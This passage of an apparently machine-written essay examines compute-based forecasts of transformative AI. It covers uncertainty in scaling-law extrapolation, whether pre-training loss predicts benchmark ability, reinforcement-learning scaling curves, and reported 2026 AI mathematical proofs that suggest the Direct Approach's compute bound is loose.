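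The accuracy of a scaling forecast also depends on how much the slope varies. For the earlier ladder of five runs, a forecast at 10³⁵ FLOP has w = 4 and τ = 13, so the square root of τ + τ²/w is 7.4. The error, in orders of magnitude of compute, is 7.4 times the size of a typical shock relative to the slope. If the drop in log reducible loss typically varies by 5 percent from one order of magnitude of compute to the next, the error is about 0.4 orders. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the shocks of fast-improving technologies are about three quarters as large as their yearly improvement. Shocks of that relative size would produce an error of 5.6 orders.

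Scaling ladders look much smoother than technology prices, which is a good reason to trust their extrapolations more. But each ladder follows one training recipe, while the technology data cover decades of changing methods. A forecast 11 orders of magnitude ahead would also have to hold as methods change.

### Priors over many curve shapes

A forecaster can avoid committing to one formula by starting with a prior over many possible curves. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated artificial scaling curves from such a prior. Some fell smoothly, some had up to three breaks, and some fell, rose and fell again. They trained a transformer to take the early points of a curve and output a probability distribution for the later ones. The transformer predicted real scaling curves better than fits of individual formulas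 did, especially when there were few points.

Whenever the observed part of an artificial curve ended while falling, Lee and colleagues let the curve continue without another break. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unexpected break, so including such cases would produce very wide intervals and poor predictions. This is sensible for short forecasts, but over 11 orders of magnitude it assumes an answer to the main question, which is whether the trend will persist. Under their training prior, a falling curve has no chance of another break, whereas under the persistence model the chance is at least 0.5 in every long extrapolation in the table.

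A different prior could allow for future breaks, but the data would do little to correct it. By Bayes' rule, two curves that fit the measurements equally well keep the relative odds they had in the prior. For example, if a forecaster starts with even odds between the earlier curve with a floor and the one with a slow second power law, and both fit the ladder's measurements about equally well, the odds stay nearly even. The forecast at 10³⁵ FLOP then depends mostly on the forecaster's prior.

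### How forecasters widen their estimates

Forecasters often use judgment to account for these doubts. Barnett, who helped develop the Direct Approach, centers his distribution for the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2023 algorithms on about 10³² FLOP. The standard deviation is about three orders of magnitude, so he gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the requirement falls between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵ FLOP. Because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, he chose the center by shifting its distribution down a few orders of magnitude.

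This spread is about ten times the sampling error in the earlier example with a known floor, but less than half the spread implied by the method's inputs. Those inputs span 14 orders of magnitude between the 15th and 85th percentiles, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly seven orders. Barnett's estimate therefore allows for considerable uncertainty in the fit but fairly little in how much imitation AI needs to achieve.

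A symmetric spread may also understate the chance of very high requirements. If a break came halfway to the worked example's target, a 35 percent fall in the exponent would raise the requirement by three orders of magnitude, but the exponent would have to more than double to lower the requirement by the same factor.

Barnett also widened his forecast of dates. In 2023 he expected transformative AI within about 15 years if there were no major delays, but his overall median was 20 to 30 years after allowing for delays and errors in the model. A critic pointed out that doubts about the model should also make a very early arrival more likely. Barnett raised his probability of arrival before 2030 from 2 percent to 5 percent and later to 18 percent, although he attributed the revision mostly to limits of the tool he used to draw the curve.

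### Trends that stopped and trends that didn't

Some skeptics think that even a forecast with a wide distribution around an extrapolated curve relies too heavily on the trend. They argue that every exponential trend eventually ends and that the trend line doesn't show when the end is near. Chipmakers stopped raising processor clock speeds in the 2000s, when further increases cost too much and did little for overall performance. Airplane speeds leveled off in the 1970s as airlines came to care more about fuel. In 2024, these skeptics thought language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none.

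Developers have since trained much larger models, including Grok 4, so scaling had not already ended. The skeptics' argument is stronger against predicted dates than against the scaling law itself. Airlines stopped paying for speed, but the physical relation between thrust and speed stayed the same. If AI developers similarly stopped paying for larger models, progress would come later than forecast, but reaching a given loss would take the same amount of compute.

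*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the opposing case through an invented debate between a believer and a skeptic. The believer argues that a trend that has held for eight orders of magnitude should hold for the next eight, that engineers have repeatedly overcome obstacles that seemed likely to end Moore's law, and that GPT-4 overcame limits critics had attributed to neural networks. Patel himself gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AI able to automate most cognitive work by 2040.

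Under the persistence model, a trend that has held for eight orders of magnitude has only an even chance of holding for the next eight, and one past break reduces that chance to a quarter. Failed predictions that the trend would end are a good reason to doubt the people who made them, but they add nothing to the evidence from its survival, because the eight orders already include the stretches over which those predictions failed. Moore's law is also a selective example of persistence, because clock speeds stalled while the number of transistors on the same chips kept growing.

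## Whether extrapolated loss predicts ability

A forecaster who knew a future model's exact loss would still have to work out what the model could do. The Direct Approach infers this by arguing that a model must be about as capable as a human if no expert can tell its text from the human's. Most other researchers compare the losses of existing models with their scores on tests. Barnett and Besiroglu recommended such comparisons to make their Direct Approach more empirical.

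### Smooth loss and sudden success

Test scores can jump while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a problem has a 20-token answer and the model must get every token right to score. If its loss on the answer averages ℓ nats per token, it produces the whole answer with probability e^(−20ℓ). In the table, ℓ halves with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss per answer token (nats) | Chance of a fully correct answer |
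|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.8 | 0.00001% |
| 10²¹ | 0.4 | 0.03% |
| 10²² | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| 10²³ | 0.1 | 14% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.05 | 37% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.025 | 61% |

A researcher who gave 1,000 such problems to the two smallest models would probably see no correct answers. The researcher could still foresee the improvement from the loss on the answer tokens, but not from the loss on general text. If such answers make up a millionth of all text, the fall from 0.8 to 0.1 nats lowers the general loss by less than a millionth of a nat.

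Multiple-choice scores can also fail to reflect progress, because they depend on whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. If training makes all four options ten times as probable, the loss on the right answer falls by 2.3 nats but the score stays the same.

### How often scores follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had given to language models of different sizes, trained on several collections of text. For each test they looked for the relation

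y = a·e^(c·x) + b,

where x is the model's loss on held-out text and y is its score. This becomes a straight line once the loss is transformed, so it is easy to extrapolate. Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39 percent, followed it closely. On some of the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. Others were very noisy or had no trend, and a few stayed flat before a sudden rise. An S-shaped curve describes the last group well afterwards, but models below the rise give little information about where it will come.

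Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. Ten of the tests also appear in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, who used different prompts, different model designs and, in some cases, a different number of answer choices. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39 percent figure therefore describes one set of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement might raise it.

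The choice of held-out text can also change which training data looks better. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, models trained on the RedPajama collection looked better than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on program code.

### Equal loss and equal ability

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and studied one feature of the training setup at a time. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect on the relation between loss on general text and loss on test questions, and the tokenizer and architecture had little effect. Even Mamba, which works quite differently from the transformers behind most language models, fell on nearly the same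 curve. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on tests.

Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Two transformers with 417 million parameters had the same average loss, 3.58, across five collections of general text. On the test questions, the one trained on web pages filtered for educational value had an average loss of 4.04, and the one trained on C4 had 4.78. Even when models are trained on the same data, their curves match only approximately. A Mamba model and a transformer trained on the filtered pages both reached a loss of 2.90 on such pages, but their losses on a set of easy science questions were 5.27 and 5.73.

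Both findings can be true because Lourie and colleagues looked at test scores, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues defined performance as the loss on the correct answer, which can fall steadily while accuracy stays the same. One of the Mamba models in the Mayilvahanan study never did better than guessing on a harder set of science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve throughout.

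Even if models with equal loss have equal ability, ability at lower losses may also be hard to predict. All models trained on the same data would share one curve from loss to ability, but that curve could have any shape. In the 20-token example, every model with an answer loss of 0.1 nats succeeds 14 percent of the time, but someone who had seen only models above 0.4 nats would have no successes from which to predict this. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues accept both that models with equal loss have equal capabilities and that those capabilities can be hard to know in advance.

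A developer comparing two designs can pick the one with the lower loss and expect it to do better on tests too. Loss is much less useful for a distant forecast because, as far as anyone can tell, no existing model has a loss within 0.0045 nats of the entropy of human text, so nobody can measure what such a model could do.

### Predicting scores directly from compute

Researchers at Apple made a more optimistic case in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy Q to compute without going through the loss:

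−log Q = A/C^α.

The 20-token example fits the same formula, so the formula can describe a score that starts near zero and then rises steeply. When the researchers predicted the accuracy of larger models, the direct formula had an average relative error of about 2 percent. Two other methods first predicted the loss and then converted it into accuracy. They often fitted the smaller models better, but their errors on the larger models were 6 to 7 percent, and mistakes in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted accuracy.

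The Apple team tested the formula under favorable conditions. It kept the data mixture and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and it fitted only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, so each fit began after the ability had appeared. Even then, extrapolation became reliable only above a compute threshold that varied by test. Models trained on C4 alone scored no better than chance on code and mathematics, so more compute does not produce an ability if the data lack the relevant material.

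The formula's predicted accuracy also approaches 100 percent on every test as compute grows. Even if the formula held for another ten orders of magnitude, it would predict only that models answer the questions on these tests correctly.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports low errors when predicting accuracy on 14 benchmarks from losses on separate sets of text. An accurate fit needed more than 200 sets. The Direct Approach extrapolates a single average loss, which leaves out most of this information.

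### Reinforcement learning follows other curves

Developers now follow pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, with a long stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. For its R1-Zero model, DeepSeek used 3.75 percent as much compute in this stage as in pre-training. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggested that the company had used about equal amounts of compute for the two stages.

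Success rates can't exceed 100 percent, so they need a different kind of curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the success rate up to 100,000.

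The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The uncertainty was about 0.02, based on repeated runs of a single recipe. Larger models and longer answers also raised the ceiling. Some methods that performed better at small compute budgets had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared them early would have chosen the wrong one.

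Other researchers use a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which is hard to tell apart from an S-curve over a short range. The table compares a straight line with an S-curve that starts at 30 percent, has a ceiling of 70 percent and uses B = 1. The line is tangent to the S-curve at the curve's midpoint.

| Compute relative to the midpoint | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43.3% | 43.1% |
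| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 66.4% | 73.0% |
| 100 | 69.6% | 96.1% |
| 1,000 | 70.0% | 119.1% |

The curves differ by at most 0.3 percentage points over a fourfold range of compute, far less than the noise in most tests. They differ by 26 points at 100 times the midpoint, and the line passes 100 percent slightly beyond that.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, encountered this problem with real models. They trained one copy of the base model Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 training steps, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350, which almost doubled the compute. Adding the coding problems was enough to change which formula predicted the later scores better.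 The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The other leveled off on several tests and on average, as the S-curve predicted, and the straight line overestimated its scores by a growing amount.

Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified model in which training shifts the probabilities of different problem-solving strategies. Each formula is a local approximation, and the bound on its error grows with the square of the range it covers. The theory explains why both fit well but gives no reason to extend either one far. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) adds another candidate, a power law in the test loss that tends to saturate.

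Pre-training loss still predicts ability after this second stage, at least in a narrow domain. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Across 36 combinations of the two stages, models with lower pre-training loss tended to solve more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest amount and 0.99 at the largest. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. A smaller experiment with a mathematics model showed a similar pattern.

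Shen and colleagues could estimate the ceiling of the reward curve only for models with 20 million parameters, because their larger runs ended before the curve flattened. Such a ceiling is therefore as hard to estimate as the floor of a loss curve.

Reinforcement learning improves models partly by making them more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. In the chess experiments, the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt kept rising, but for larger models the chance of solving it within 16 attempts hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics often raised success on the first attempt and lowered success within 1,024 attempts. But both measures rose on one planning task that the base model rarely solved. Anyone forecasting ability therefore has to state how many attempts the model gets.

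### Requirements and events by late 2026

In October 2026, AI settled two central questions about how much computation problems require. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-held assumption that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. Many other results relied on that assumption, and its refutation is the subject of Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Both results came with versions that a computer can check line by line.

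If the compute used in the largest training runs has kept growing at Epoch AI's estimated rate of fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run in December 2026 uses about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The loss-based estimates of 10³² to 10³⁵ FLOP are 20,000 to 20 million times higher.

Planned data centers would close little of this gap. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have enough capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If each run takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Barnett and Besiroglu gave for the largest run of early 2023, the site could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year.

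| Run or requirement | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Trend for December 2026 | About 5 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| One year at the Wisconsin site, late 2027 capacity | About 3 × 10²⁸ | 50 |
| Passing off one average paper, refit | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 320 |
| Passing off one average paper, Hoffmann's constants | 1.1 × 10³¹ | 22,000 |
| Worked example (21,000 tokens), refit | 2.8 × 10³² | 560,000 |
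| Worked example (21,000 tokens), Hoffmann's constants | 5.8 × 10³⁴ | 120 million |

Better algorithms narrow the gap, since the requirements are based on the methods of 2022 or 2023. But even if algorithms had become ten times as efficient every year since early 2023, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be equivalent to only about 2.5 × 10³¹ FLOP with the older methods, which is still below the bottom of the range.

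The Direct Approach also predicts how much text a model with Grok 4's compute could write before a judge could tell it from a human. With the usual slowdown of 53, the judge would need about 1,200 tokens using Hoffmann's constants and 2,000 using the refit, both well under half the length of an average paper. By this measure, frontier models should be far from matching a working scientist, yet a model has settled questions that specialists had worked on for years.

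### A loose upper bound

The October proofs are consistent with the Direct Approach, which gives an upper bound on the compute needed and so allows for success with less. Only a model that reached the target loss and still lacked the ability would refute it.

The proofs do show that the bound is very loose for at least one important kind of research. If the model that produced them used about as much compute as the trend suggests, the requirement for imitating one paper is about 30 times what this work needed on the refit and 2,000 times on Hoffmann's constants. The requirement for 21,000 tokens is more than 50,000 times what it needed on either fit. As a central estimate for research-level mathematics, 10³² to 10³⁵ FLOP was far too high.

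The gap is so large because a proof doesn't have to look human. A judge can identify a model by its phrasing, but a proof checker tests only whether each step is valid. The model can also fail on most attempts and still find a proof. If one attempt in 1,000 yields a valid proof, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one, and the checker will find it. A judge reading typical attempts would quickly notice the errors. Reinforcement learning widens the gap because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written them that way.

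For the same reason, the proofs are not evidence that the loss curve continues. They do not show how far current models are from the entropy of human text, or whether 10³² FLOP would produce 21,000 tokens that a skilled judge could not tell from a person's, which nobody has come close to testing.

They also don't establish how much compute transformative AI needs. Mathematics is unusually suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and much of the work in an economy can't be checked this way. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics reliably improved mathematics but had mixed effects elsewhere. On many tests in other areas, training on the same problems raised scores for one model family, Qwen or Gemma, and lowered them for the other. Success at proofs is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do in management, laboratory work or medicine.

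Still, AI has now done some of the scientific work that Epoch AI used as its reference point, with far less compute than the bound for imitating a paper. That is a good reason to lower the compute estimate for transformative AI too. Barnett and Besiroglu's update on past training runs would instead raise the estimate if a forecaster judged that the 2026 runs had not produced transformative AI.
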